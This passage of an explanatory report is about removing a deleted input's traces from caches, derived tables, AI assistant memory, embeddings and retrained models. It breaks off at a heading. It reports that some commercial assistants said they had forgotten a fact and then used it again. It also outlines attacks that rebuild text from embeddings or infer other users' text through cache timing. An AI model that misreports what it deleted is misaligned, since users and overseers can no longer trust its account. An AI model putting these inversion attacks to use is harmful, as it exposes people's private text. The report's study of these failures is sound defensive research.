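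### How often invalidation fails

Meta, formerly Facebook, has published several measurements of how reliably its caches update when data changes. The later ones concern TAO, the cache in front of its social-network databases.

| Source | What it counted | Time allowed | Share up to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishtala and colleagues | One in a million deletions over 30 days, within the region holding the main databases | 1 second | 99.99% |
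| | | 1 hour | 99.999% |
| | The same, between other regions | 1 second | 99.9% |
| | | 10 minutes | 99.99% |
| Meta | Writes to TAO | 5 minutes | 99.99999999% |
| Lyerly and colleagues | A sample of writes to TAO over 7 days, reread in every region | 2 seconds | 99.993% |

Meta's figure of ten nines, up from six nines some years earlier, means fewer than one write in 10 billion was still inconsistent after five minutes. The figure comes from a monitoring program called Polaris, which receives the same invalidation messages as a cache server and then queries every copy of the cache for the value. If a copy returns an older version, Polaris queries it again later. It checks the database only if the mismatch lasts, because such checks use a lot of computing resources. Meta does not say how many days of data the figure covers.

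The 2025 figure, about 70,000 stale results per billion checks, looks far worse mainly because it allows two seconds instead of five minutes. Lyerly and colleagues reduced this with Skybridge, a second, lighter stream of messages that carries only the keys of changed items and the times of the changes. When the main stream falls behind, TAO can use Skybridge to check whether its copy of an item might be old. If too many items need checking, ordinary reads still return whatever TAO has cached. With Skybridge, these reads reached 99.9993%, or about 7,000 stale results per billion. Reads that return an error instead reached 99.99998%, or about 200 per billion.

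These numbers measure how reliably a change to an item reaches its copies. They do not cover unrecorded dependencies, so a system could score ten nines on Meta's measure and still serve the outdated budgeting answer for years.

### Repairing an average and a maximum

Clearing the cached answers helps only if the table behind them is right. The company could recompute the table from the 49 true notes. With millions of notes, it would be quicker to work out how the deletion changes the stored result, which database researchers call incremental view maintenance.

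The average needs only subtraction:

(50 × 109.8 − 590) / 49 = (5,490 − 590) / 49 = 100

The company has to know the old average, the number of notes and the false cost, but it doesn't need to have kept the other 49 notes.

The maximum is different because a stored value of 590 shows only that no other note has a higher cost. To find the new maximum, the company has to check the other 49 notes or a record of their costs, such as a sorted list. The same is true of minimums and medians, while sums and counts can be updated like the average. The maximum needs no repair if the deleted cost was below it.

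Subtraction is easy to get wrong. If the table stored the average rounded to 110, the same calculation would give 100.2. If somebody had edited the false cost to 490 after the software computed the average, subtracting 490 would give 102. If a lost confirmation caused the system to subtract the note twice, the average would fall to about 89.8. Unlike Facebook's deletions, subtractions are not safe to repeat, so the system has to record which ones it has already made.

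For a stored table, the system can keep a count of how many times the query produced each row, which is the number Green and colleagues' polynomials give. It lowers the count after each deletion and drops the row when the count reaches zero.

### Rebuilding only what changed

Some computations have no convenient formula for undoing one input. Build systems, which turn source code into finished programs, take a more general approach. They track which files each step reads and rerun only the steps a change could affect. Mokhov and colleagues show that spreadsheets work in much the same way, with cells in place of files and formulas in place of steps.

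They also define a build as correct if it leaves the inputs unchanged and if recomputing any derived value from the final inputs and intermediate results gives exactly the stored value. For the repair company, the table must match what the software would compute from the 49 notes, and each answer must match what the software would produce from that table.

Some build systems can also stop a rebuild early when a recompiled file hasn't changed. If a programmer adds a comment to a source file, the system recompiles it, but the compiled version usually comes out the same, so the system can skip rebuilding anything that depends only on that version. Mokhov and colleagues call this early cutoff. Bazel supports it, but Make, the oldest widely used build system, does not.

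Early cutoff addresses one weakness of the closure, which is that it includes everything the input might have affected, even results that would be the same without it. Suppose the false note had given a cost of 100. Removing it would leave the average at 100 and the maximum unchanged. All 40 answers would be in the note's closure, but the company would not have to replace any of them, because the table they came from would be the same.

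An input's influence can also disappear after several steps. Mokhov and colleagues illustrate this with a number sequence in which each even number is followed by its half and each odd number by three times itself plus one. The sequence from 6 begins 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, and the sequence from 40 begins 40, 20, 10, 5, 16. If somebody replaces the 6 with 40, the system has to recompute only two numbers before reaching a 10 that was already there. Nothing after that point differs, so if the system follows every dependency, the old input certainly no longer matters there.

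### When updating gives the same result as starting again

Self-adjusting computation applies the same idea inside a single program. As the program runs, it keeps a trace of the changeable values it reads and the code that uses each one. When an input changes, an update procedure goes through the trace, reruns the code that used any value that is now different, and replaces that part of the trace. It keeps the rest of the recorded work.

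A program could find the maximum repair cost by comparing the 50 costs in pairs, then pairing up the larger cost from each pair, and so on, which takes 49 comparisons. Blanking out the false cost affects at most 6 of them. Redoing those 6 takes little computation because the trace has kept the other costs they need.

Acar, Blume and Donham (2007), in *A Consistent Semantics of Self-adjusting Computation*, proved that such shortcuts do not alter the result. Let e be a program and σ the contents of memory when it starts, and write e↑σ for the program with every memory location replaced by the value stored there. Their correctness theorem says:

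if running e from σ, with any amount of reuse, gives result v and memory σ′, then running e↑σ from scratch gives v↑σ′

Two runs from the same starting point therefore give the same result even if they reuse different pieces of earlier work. When Acar and colleagues checked the proof by computer, they found that their original handwritten version was wrong.

With the 49 true notes as input, the theorem guarantees the same maximum that a fresh run on those notes would find, but not that 590 has gone from memory. The updated system may still have leftover data that the result no longer refers to. Garg and colleagues' definition of deletion compares the collector's entire memory, so it would count this leftover data as a difference.

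The theorem's guarantee also requires accurate dependencies. In the implementation that Acar and colleagues describe, the programmer lists the variables that each reusable piece of code depends on. If the programmer leaves one out, the system may reuse a result that should have changed.

### Four conditions for an exact result

Recomputation can exactly remove an input's influence if the system has a complete record of dependencies, still holds the other sources, gets the same output whenever it repeats a computation, and can reach every copy of the old result.

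Strictly speaking, no record of dependencies is complete. Mokhov and colleagues doubt that any build system records every dependency, including details as small as the processor model. Most such details don't affect an average, but an unrecorded input file might.

Keeping the sources can conflict with other ways of limiting harm. A company that deletes its repair notes after 90 days leaves fewer places where a false note can remain, but it can no longer correct its maximum.

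The digest may not be repeatable, because a language model may word it differently each time. For computations that involve chance, Mokhov and colleagues relax their definition and require only that the stored value be one the computation could have produced. This is weaker than an exact guarantee for a random process, which requires every outcome to have the right probability. For example, someone could generate 20 new digests from the 49 notes, keep the one most like the old digest, and still meet the relaxed definition.

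Unrepeatable steps can also leave a system inconsistent with itself. In an example from Mokhov and colleagues, one step measures a program's performance and another turns the measurements into a report. The system loses the measurements and takes them again, with slightly different results. It then fetches the old report from a shared cache, where it was stored under the hash of the unchanged program, so the report describes the lost measurements instead of the new ones.

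The main difficulty with backups is reaching every copy. Last week's backup of the company's systems may contain the false note, the average of 109.8 and some of the cached answers, often in a format that doesn't allow single records to be edited. The derivation graph may not list the backup. Restoring the backup would bring all of this data back, so the company has to keep a list of deletions, reapply them after each restoration and recompute the results. But the backup may also be the only remaining copy of the other 49 notes.

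Many databases delete a row by marking it as deleted, and remove the data only when they next rewrite the file. Until then, recomputing the average through the database gives 100, but a program that reads the files directly may miss the marker and produce 109.8 again.

The company's record of dependencies usually doesn't extend past the figures it sends to others. A customer who received the average can correct it by subtraction, given the number of notes and the false cost, but one who received only the maximum needs a new figure from the company. In either case the company can only ask the customer to make the change, which is all that Garg and colleagues' weaker definition requires.

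The effects of a bad cached value can remain after the value is corrected. Meta once used TAO to look up which region stored each person's messages. After the company moved one user's storage, some copies of TAO still gave the old region, so messages from different friends went to different regions and neither region had all of them. Correcting the cache would not move messages that had already gone to the wrong region. Engineers could move those messages afterwards, but nobody can rerun a conversation in which the help desk quoted 109.8 and the customer went elsewhere.

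Losing the customer also affects the data. If the help desk had quoted 100, the customer might have ordered the repair, and the company would have a note about it. Recomputing from the 49 true notes gives exactly the right result for those notes, but the twin that never received the false note might have 50 notes. The recomputed result matches the twin's only if the false note had no effect on which other notes exist.

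### Destroying the key instead of the data

Encryption offers a way to delete data from backups that nobody can edit. The company encrypts each repair note with a different key before storing it, and keeps the keys in a separate store, outside the ordinary backups. When the company destroys a note's key, every encrypted copy of that note becomes unreadable, including any the company has lost track of.

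The keys need backups too, because losing them would mean losing every note. If the company keeps those backups for 30 days, a deleted key can be recovered and used to read the note for up to 30 days. This is still a much smaller problem than the original one, since the key store is tiny and the company can overwrite its backups often. Each item the company might need to delete also needs its own key. With a single key for the whole table, the company could not destroy the false note without losing the other 49.

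A larger gap is that destroying a note's key doesn't remove what was derived from the note. The software had to decrypt the note to compute the average, and the 109.8 remains in the table and in any backup of it. The company could encrypt the digest so that reading it requires the keys to all 50 notes. Destroying one key would then make the digest unreadable too, and the company would have to write a new one from the remaining notes. For this to work, the company would need to know which notes went into each artifact at the time it created the artifact. Destroying a key also doesn't affect copies that someone has already made of the key or the decrypted note.

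Even where it works, the encrypted note remains in the backup, where its presence and size are visible. The twin's backup would contain no such note. The note's contents are safe only from people who cannot break the encryption, and anyone who keeps a copy can try again if a weakness is found later.

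## Summaries, embeddings and the memories of AI assistants

The company can remove the false note from its average by subtraction, but no such formula exists for the digest. A language model writes a digest one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each one from everything in its context. The false note could therefore have affected any sentence, including those about other repairs. It might have led the model to open with costs instead of breakdowns, or to write that prices vary widely.

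Searching the digest for "590" will not find these effects, or a paraphrase such as "one repair cost nearly six hundred". If the company cuts the sentences about the false repair, the rest of the digest may still differ from what it would have been if the false repair had never been in the input.

Writing a new digest from the 49 true notes solves that problem, but the 6 memory entries still come from the old one. Early cutoff rarely helps, because a rewritten digest almost always has different wording, even where the note made no difference. Somebody therefore also has to check or replace the entries.

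### Layers of state in a long-running assistant

An assistant that works for someone over weeks can hold traces of the note in several forms.

| Layer | What it contains | Possible trace of the false note |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Messages, documents and results from tools | The note, and replies based on it |
| Compressed summary | Model-written text that replaces older messages | "One repair cost nearly six hundred" |
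| Stored memories | Facts and preferences kept for later sessions | "Avoid the supplier used in June" |
| Plans | Steps the assistant has prepared but not taken | A draft request for a larger budget |
| Embeddings | Lists of numbers used to search stored text | An embedding of the note or the digest |
| Cached attention state | Numbers the model computed while reading | Values for the note and for all later text |

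Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) add permissions, login credentials and lists of open commitments in *Always-On Agents*, their survey of such systems. They classified 435 works and found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving this state than on recovering from errors in it or giving it up.

Commercial deletion features tend to cover only some of the layers where information is stored. Ohrimenko asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it used the fact in the next exchange. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it would not retain it, but later referred to the fact because it was still in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its replies to those prompts still revealed the information. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails.

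### Rebuilding text from embeddings

Some companies keep embeddings instead of text because they assume nobody can turn the numbers back into words. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested that assumption in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* by using vec2text, an attack first published in 2023, on two commercial embedding models.

The attack uses two trained models. The first guesses a text from the stolen embedding. The attacker then computes the embedding of the guess, and the second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to revise the text. Elaasar and Lopes allowed up to five revisions. The attacker needs the stolen embedding and a way to embed texts they choose, but no access to the embedding model's internals.

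They ran the attack on 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of texts the attack rebuilt exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| The general instructions, paraphrased | 19.8% | 12.6% |
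| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% |

Many health questions follow a pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...", so the attack may have guessed part of the text. Elaasar and Lopes did not run it without the embedding to see how much it could guess. They also did not measure how often it recovers numbers, so the table can't be used to estimate the chance of getting 590 back from the note's embedding. These rates are not an upper limit, because the original 2023 attack, in its strongest setting and on different data, rebuilt 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

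Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two of them, ALGEN and Zero2Text. ALGEN uses a small number of leaked embeddings to learn a simple mapping from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's own. In Zero2Text, which needs no leaked examples, a language model proposes sentences and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. Every attack the paper lists still requires either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings.

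An operator should therefore treat an embedding as a partial copy of its text and delete both together.

### Cached attention state

When a language model processes text, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each attention layer. These lists determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. Services store them in a KV cache so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation before every new token.

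The cache can expose the text it was computed from. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) points out that its entries correspond one to one with the input tokens, which may allow anyone holding the cache to rebuild the prompt. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how attackers without direct access to a shared cache can still learn about other users' text. They submit a piece of text and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that the text was already cached because somebody else had sent it.

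Removing the note's entries from the cache is not enough, because the model used the note when computing the entries for later tokens. Yao and colleagues tried this in three sets of simulated tasks, with 30 episodes in each, and the assistant still revealed the deleted item in 13%, 63% and 93% of episodes. Its choice of tools also differed more from its twin's than it did without the deletion, because the deletion left a cache that the model misread.

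Some newer models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that every token updates. This state has no separate entry for the note that an operator could delete. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, trained a classifier to infer private facts from this state early in a conversation. The unchanged classifier could still infer them after the conversation had moved on to public topics. They also copied the state from one conversation into another, which altered the model's later decisions. To clean such a model's state exactly, the operator needs a copy saved before the note arrived, or has to process the conversation again from the start.

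### Replaying a session without the bad input

Yao and colleagues call the removal of an input from a running assistant execution-state unlearning, and they give conditions under which it can be exact. They model a session as a series of steps:

R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t)

R_t is the assistant's whole state after step t, including its cache, summaries and plans. The observation o_t is the input from outside at that step, such as a user's message or a tool's result. F is the model and the software around it. The bad input arrives at step τ, and the session has reached step T.

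The assistant and its twin receive the same observations before step τ, so their states are identical up to step τ − 1. The operator can keep this clean prefix. With a KV cache, the operator only has to cut off everything from step τ onward.

From step τ on, every step reads a state that the input may have affected. Everything produced from then on, called the tainted suffix, may therefore be contaminated unless someone can show which parts of the state each step used. The operator removes the input from o_τ, leaves the other observations unchanged, and reruns each step in the suffix. Each replayed step starts from the twin's state and receives the twin's observation, so it ends in the twin's next state.

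The replay takes T − τ + 1 steps. If the false note arrived at step 80 of a 100-step session, the operator keeps steps 1 to 79 and reruns steps 80 to 100:

100 − 80 + 1 = 21 steps

Restarting the whole session would take 100 steps. If the note had arrived at step 5, the replay would take 96 steps, only four fewer.

No exact method that can only read saved records and run F can do better in the worst case. Every saved state from step 80 onward may differ from the twin's, so the last usable one is the state after step 79. Each run of F advances the session by one step, so reaching step 100 from there takes 21 runs. If a step's text would be the same in the twin's session, its run can still be much faster, because the model can read the recorded text back in instead of writing it again.

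### Where the assumptions fail

The proof needs repeatable decoding, meaning that the model always produces the same text from the same state. Most services pick tokens partly at random, so the operator has to record and reuse the random choices. The operator also needs the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn. When Yao and colleagues reused the random choices, all 450 replayed outputs matched the twin's token for token. With fresh random choices, they detected no difference in behaviour, though they note that this does not prove there is none.

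The second assumption is that the twin would have received the same observations as those recorded, apart from the deleted input. Software can often ensure this for tools by restoring an earlier copy of the files and databases they use, but it cannot do so for people. Suppose the assistant mentions the 590 repair at step 81 and the user asks at step 82 why it cost so much. The twin would never have mentioned the repair, so its user would have written something else. Replaying the recorded question puts the false repair back into the session.

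The third assumption is that the assistant has not changed anything outside the session since the input arrived. If it sent a customer a quotation at step 90, a replay can produce the quotation that the twin would have sent but cannot retract the one already sent. Yao and colleagues' method simulates such actions during the replay, which at least prevents the assistant from sending a second quotation.

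The theorem therefore fits an assistant working alone on reversible tasks, such as searching documents and drafting a report. It is a much worse fit for a long conversation with a person, because most of what the person writes is a response to the assistant.

### What ordinary deletion leaves behind

To compare replay with simpler ways of forgetting, Yao and colleagues built 280 episodes from three existing test suites. In each episode, an assistant retrieved an item from its memory or a tool's result, then used it in an answer and, in some suites, in a summary or plan. They reran each episode without the item to obtain a twin. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

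Each percentage in the table is the share of episodes in which the item appeared in a later answer, tool request or saved memory. The last column compares the assistant's use of tools with its twin's, and 0 means no difference.

| What the operator does | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo | Difference from twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 |
| Deletes the memory record | 86% | 100% | 97% | 0.37 |
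| Tells the assistant to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% | 0.39 |
| Removes the source but keeps what came from it | 84% | 94% | 39% | 0.33 |
| Removes the source and everything derived from it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Replays the session without the item | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Deleting the memory record made no difference, because the session already contained the item in other forms. Telling the assistant to forget the item appeared to work better only because of the question used to test it. When Yao and colleagues asked the same assistants six different questions, every assistant revealed the item at least once. Asking what the assistant had been told to forget revealed the item in at least 87% of cases.

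Removing everything derived from the item stopped the leaks but also deleted summaries and plans that the assistant's twin would have had in some form. Only replay both removed the item and restored that material.

Replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens per episode, against 1,235 for a full restart. Much of that reduction comes from ordinary caching, since a restart that reused the cached prefix recomputed only 202. The rest depended on favourable conditions, in which half of the turns after the item arrived were unrelated to it and the software had a perfect record of which ones. Without unrelated turns, replay recomputes as many tokens as a restart with caching.

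An input can also affect what an assistant does without appearing in anything it writes. In another 30 episodes, the user told the assistant to avoid one provider and then withdrew the preference. The assistant next chose between that provider and a very similar one. Twins that had never received the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time. The assistant avoided it 100% of the time when nothing was deleted, and 80% of the time when the operator removed the source but kept the assistant's own notes. The assistant did not state the preference in any of these cases, so a search for the words would have found nothing. Replay brought the rate back to 32%.

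Since the twins' rate was 32%, the preference accounts for only 48 of the 80 percentage points.

### Secrets that survive in pieces

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh and colleagues' test with matched agents, the software copies the text of all messages into a summary, then deletes the message containing the secret but leaves the summary unchanged. A single direct question recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of secrets and wording. The matched agents that had never received the secret produced it in none of the 400 cases.

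Models could recover a secret even when no complete copy of it survived in memory. In a further experiment, each secret was a code made of a region, a word and a number. The memory held the three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the full code in 62% to 99% of cases. On familiar kinds of secrets, Qwen did better with the separate parts (82%) than with the complete code (54%).

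When Saleh and colleagues left out the number, no model produced a full code, but the replies still contained the region or the word in 66% to 100% of cases. A test that checks only for the complete secret would score this as perfect deletion.

An assistant that repeats a deleted secret may also save it again. Qwen had disclosed a familiar kind of secret in 76 cases. It could repeat the secret in a new session in 64 of them, and in all 76 after it was allowed to save its own answer. The other two models showed no consistent effect. A filter that blocked any attempt to save the exact secret prevented new copies but did not change the summary.

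Following the recorded sources did work. The software withdrew every summary that had used the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages, and recovery fell to zero in every setting tested.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The test software recorded the sources of every summary, so there was no unrecorded copy for the method to miss. The summaries were literal copies of the messages, so software could rebuild them exactly. The questions came from a fixed list, and the score counted only exact matches. The result therefore confirms that withdrawing and rebuilding the summaries closes the route the experimenters set up, but not that the method would work on an assistant that writes its own summaries and keeps incomplete records. Even within the test, zero recoveries in 200 cases is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 1.5%, since 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

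### Withdrawing first, then repairing

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the same approach on larger collections of memories, including cached results, summaries and learned procedures for using tools. Their system first withdraws everything derived from the bad input. It then rebuilds what it can, starting with the artifacts that others depend on, and tests each replacement. It puts a replacement into use only if that replacement and all the rebuilt artifacts it relies on pass their tests.

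Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected artifacts in use after a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool. MemoRepair left none in use, which follows from its design if the record of which artifacts were derived from which is complete, because its first step takes every affected artifact out of service.

The table shows the more informative result, the small share of potentially repairable artifacts that MemoRepair returned to service in two test collections.

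| Event | ToolBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| The source is deleted | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| The source is corrected | 45.1% | 33.1% |

Even with enough computation to attempt every possible repair after a deletion, the figures would have risen only to 24.6% and 5.5%. Many artifacts in MemoryArena needed the deleted source as an input, so they could not be replaced without it. If the repair company can find out what the job really cost, correcting the false note may therefore preserve more of its assistant's memory than deleting the note.

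The method becomes much less effective when even a few records are missing. When Zhao and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the edges in the derivation graph, 17.7% of the affected artifacts stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. Small gaps adding up along a chain would have a similar effect. A chain of 19 edges would be broken about 17% of the time with 1% of edges missing, and about 62% of the time with 5% missing.

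A check of format alone passed 88.6% of the replacements that were still stale. The full set of checks passed none of them, although Zhao and colleagues caution that an artifact can pass every check and still be wrong in some later situation.

### Giving the model less to read

Another way to lose less is to limit what each reply depends on. Ohrimenko's rule deletes a message and everything the model wrote from it, directly or indirectly. In an ordinary chat, the model reads at least the previous exchange before it answers, so removing one message means removing every later reply.

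Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, gives the model only the user's question and up to five earlier messages with similar embeddings. It records which messages went into each reply. In the conversation about Paris, message 6 answers an unrelated question, and the model can write it without reading message 1, so DeLLM deletes messages 1, 2, 4 and 8 but keeps message 6. If the model had always read the five latest messages, DeLLM would have had to delete message 6 too.

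This also avoids the overhead that Yao and colleagues proved unavoidable when each step reads the whole state. DeLLM's model reads only a few messages before each reply. If none of them came from the deleted message, the twin's model would have read the same ones, as long as the user had written the same things.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each described in ten short statements. After a request to delete one fact, an ordinary assistant with memory still answered questions about it correctly 96% of the time with one model and 98.5% with another. DeLLM's rate was 2.5% with both, close to the 1% to 1.7% that a model with no memory got by guessing. DeLLM still answered every question about the other facts.

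Deleting by similarity alone did much worse in a smaller test on 20 of the people, in which software deleted every message whose embedding was close enough to the request. A moderate setting left available 9% of the facts it was meant to delete and reduced correct answers about other facts from 100% to 86%. A setting broad enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate reduced them to 25.8%.

Reading less can make the assistant less useful. On questions about long conversations between two people, DeLLM's accuracy was 79% with one model and 69% with the other, compared with 84% and 76% when the models read everything. On a large collection of facts about fictional authors, DeLLM did better than reading the full memory, probably because irrelevant text no longer interfered with the model's answers.

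DeLLM's deletion rule follows dependencies only into what the model writes, so it misses related messages from the user. If a user deletes "I live in Paris" but has also written that they run beside the Seine, the second message stays. The tests also understate how much users can lose, because their questions cover facts the user stated, while the rule mostly deletes the model's replies. A user who drafted a report with the assistant could lose the draft by deleting one early message that went into it.

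How much to delete depends on why the input has to go. For a password or unlawfully held data, losing some harmless replies is usually better than leaving a trace. If the input was a wrong repair cost, somebody can check the affected replies instead of deleting them. Ohrimenko suggests showing users the full list of affected messages, with reasons, before deleting anything. The system can also replace affected summaries by writing new ones from the remaining sources.

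### When memory and weights restore each other

Some systems delete less by keeping any artifact that still has other sources. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a method called Synchronized Backflow Unlearning. The paper's formal definition requires removing everything derived from a deleted memory, but its procedure removes only what has no other support and marks some of the rest as outdated. Under that procedure, the company's digest would survive the deletion of the false note because 49 other notes support it. The digest could still contain the 590, so keeping a shared summary is safe only if the system also rewrites it.

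Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned with an assistant whose weights also contain the deleted information. If the operator cleans only the memory, the model can produce the information again and save it, and if the operator cleans only the weights, the model can read it back from memory. They call this backflow. Their method clears the memory first, so that the later change to the weights does not draw on the deleted material.

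After the memory step, the memory system's accuracy on questions about deleted items fell from 78% to 14% on one set of medical exam questions and from 84% to 30% on another. The questions are multiple choice, so a system with no trace of the deleted items would still get some right.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested whether a memory store can undo unlearning in a model's weights. They applied three unlearning methods to two models that had learned facts about fictional authors, then connected each model to a memory store. In five of the six combinations of method and model, this moved the answers about the forgotten authors closer to the correct ones. The largest change was a rise in word overlap with the correct answers from 16.8% to 30.1%.

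Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that memory can restore what unlearning removed. But they also say the memory store contained no record of the forgotten authors, so the model could not simply have looked up the answers. Entries about other authors might have helped the model recall knowledge still in its weights, or they might only have helped it write fuller sentences that shared more words with the correct answers. Either way, testing the weights alone poorly predicted how the whole assistant would behave. For one of the two models, the unlearning method with the lowest overlap when the weights were tested alone had the highest of the three once the model could use both memory and a search tool.

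## Retraining without the input

Clearing the help desk's cache and rewriting the assistant's memory do not change model A, which learned from 3 examples derived from the false note. The most direct remedy is to discard A, delete the 3 examples and fine-tune again on the other 19,997, so that none of the new model's weights depend on the deleted examples.

Retraining from scratch meets the exact guarantee by design, so researchers measure all other methods against it. However, it can require a lot of computation. Fine-tuning on 20,000 examples may take hours, but training a large language model from the beginning can take months. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives this as the reason for updates that approximate retraining with less computation, some with a proven bound on the difference. A company can also keep the exact result by organising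 its training so that less of it has to be repeated.

### Training in shards and slices

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The repair company could apply it to model A as follows:

1. Divide the 20,000 examples at random into 20 shards of 1,000, with no example in two shards.
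2. Train a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no gradients, so an example can affect only its own shard's model.
3. Divide each shard into 10 slices of 100. Train the shard's model on slice 1 and save the weights, continue on slices 1 and 2 together and save again, and so on up to slice 10.
4. Put each question to all 20 models and combine their answers, usually by majority vote.

To remove an example in slice 7, the company reloads the weights saved after slice 6, deletes the example, and repeats the training from slice 7 onward. The other 19 models stay as they are. The later rounds take longest because they include all the earlier slices, and this limits how much training slicing saves. With 10 slices, removing one randomly chosen example means repeating 70% of the shard's training on average. Using more slices lowers that average, but never below two thirds.

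Scattered deletions reduce the benefit of sharding. With S shards, a given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 1 − 1/S, and escapes all k of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards hit is therefore

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

| Examples deleted | Expected shards hit, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.85 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears once the number of deletions exceeds about three times the number of shards, or 60 deletions for the 20 shards here. Saving up requests helps a little. Handling 20 deletions one at a time takes 20 shard retrainings, about as much work as training everything once, while handling them together takes about 13. But the affected models stay in use while the company waits.

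The company could also put all examples derived from the same note into the same shard, so that removing the false note affects 1 shard instead of 2.85. To do this, it must know which note each example came from when it trains the model. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest a similar grouping for users who are likely to ask for deletion, but warn that it could make the model less fair to them.

### What sharding costs in accuracy

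In the experiments below, Bourtoule and colleagues compared SISA with retraining a single model. They used 20 shards of 50 slices each, so each model in the ensemble learned from a twentieth of the data.

| Task | Examples removed | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Reading house numbers in photographs | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
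| Recognising 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

For the ImageNet figure, an answer is right if the correct label is among the model's top five. ImageNet has about 1,280 images of each kind of object, which leaves only 64 per shard. Accuracy falls less if every shard's model starts from one already trained on public data. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted an ImageNet model to a smaller set of images with 10 shards, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points for the top answer and less than 1 for the top five. Fine-tuning model A resembles this case, provided the public model is free of the false note.

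Majority voting suits tasks with a fixed list of labels, but 20 language models rarely write the same sentence. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) instead describes adding up the models' results for estimated counts and pooling their samples for artificial data. The company could therefore have each of the 20 models write 5,000 of A's 100,000 examples. After retraining 3 of them, it would have to replace only 15,000 examples.

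SISA guarantees an exact match, but only to a SISA ensemble that never received the note. The company has to accept the ensemble's lower accuracy from the first day, even if it never has to delete anything.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. If the base model for A was finished before the false note existed, it is clean, and the company has to repeat only the fine-tuning. Any checkpoint saved during fine-tuning before the first of the 3 examples came up is also clean, and the company can resume from it. The checkpoint has to include the optimiser's state, such as the running averages of past gradients that many training programs keep, because this state also affects later steps.

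Going back to the checkpoint removes the note's influence along with everything the model learned afterwards from true examples. Restoring the rest means repeating the run from that point, and the saving depends on how early the bad examples came. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, calculates the average for m examples at random positions in a run that uses each example once. The earliest comes about 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so the company must repeat roughly

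m / (m + 1)

of the run. One bad example means repeating half, 3 mean 75%, and 20 mean 95%, even with a checkpoint saved at the ideal moment. Most fine-tuning goes through the data several times. With five passes, the earliest of the 3 examples comes a quarter of the way through the first pass, on average, so the company would have to repeat 95% of the run.

Checkpoints are therefore most useful when bad data arrives late in training and close together, as it might if the company trains its model on new notes each month. They help little when an attacker's examples are spread through shuffled data.

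### Replaying a logged run

A repeated run normally differs from the original in more than the missing examples, because the data order and other random choices also change. Abdullah X removes these differences by logging the original run. For each microbatch, the small group of examples that the processor handles at once, the software records the random seed, learning rate and training step in 32 bytes. A separate list stores the example identifiers in order.

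To delete examples, the software reloads a clean checkpoint and replays training from the log. It replaces each deleted example with a dummy text and multiplies that text's loss by zero. All other examples keep their places, and the replay reads from a copy of the data without the deleted examples.

The software adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them. If it averaged, removing one of four examples would raise the weight of each remaining example from a quarter to a third. It also skips any step that contains only deleted examples, because AdamW, a common optimiser, can change the model's weights even when the gradient is zero.

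Abdullah X tested the method on three language models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights. In every test, the replayed model matched a separate reference run bit for bit, including the optimiser's state. The reference run followed the same log and used much of the same code, so a mistake in that code could have affected both.

The tests also confirm that deleting examples can take almost as long as the original training. Deleting a random 5% of examples from the largest model's run took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original training, because one of the deleted examples came up almost at the start. The log takes up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. But it keeps the identifiers of deleted examples, which is a problem if an identifier contains a person's name.

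Even when deletion exactly matches the reference run, the model's behavior may not change. Abdullah X removed 400 of 4,000 examples about fictional authors from one model's training. The model scored nearly the same before and after deletion on questions about the removed material. The learning rate was very low, so the model may have learned little from those examples in the first place, but nobody had measured its answers before training to check.

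### What breaks an exact match

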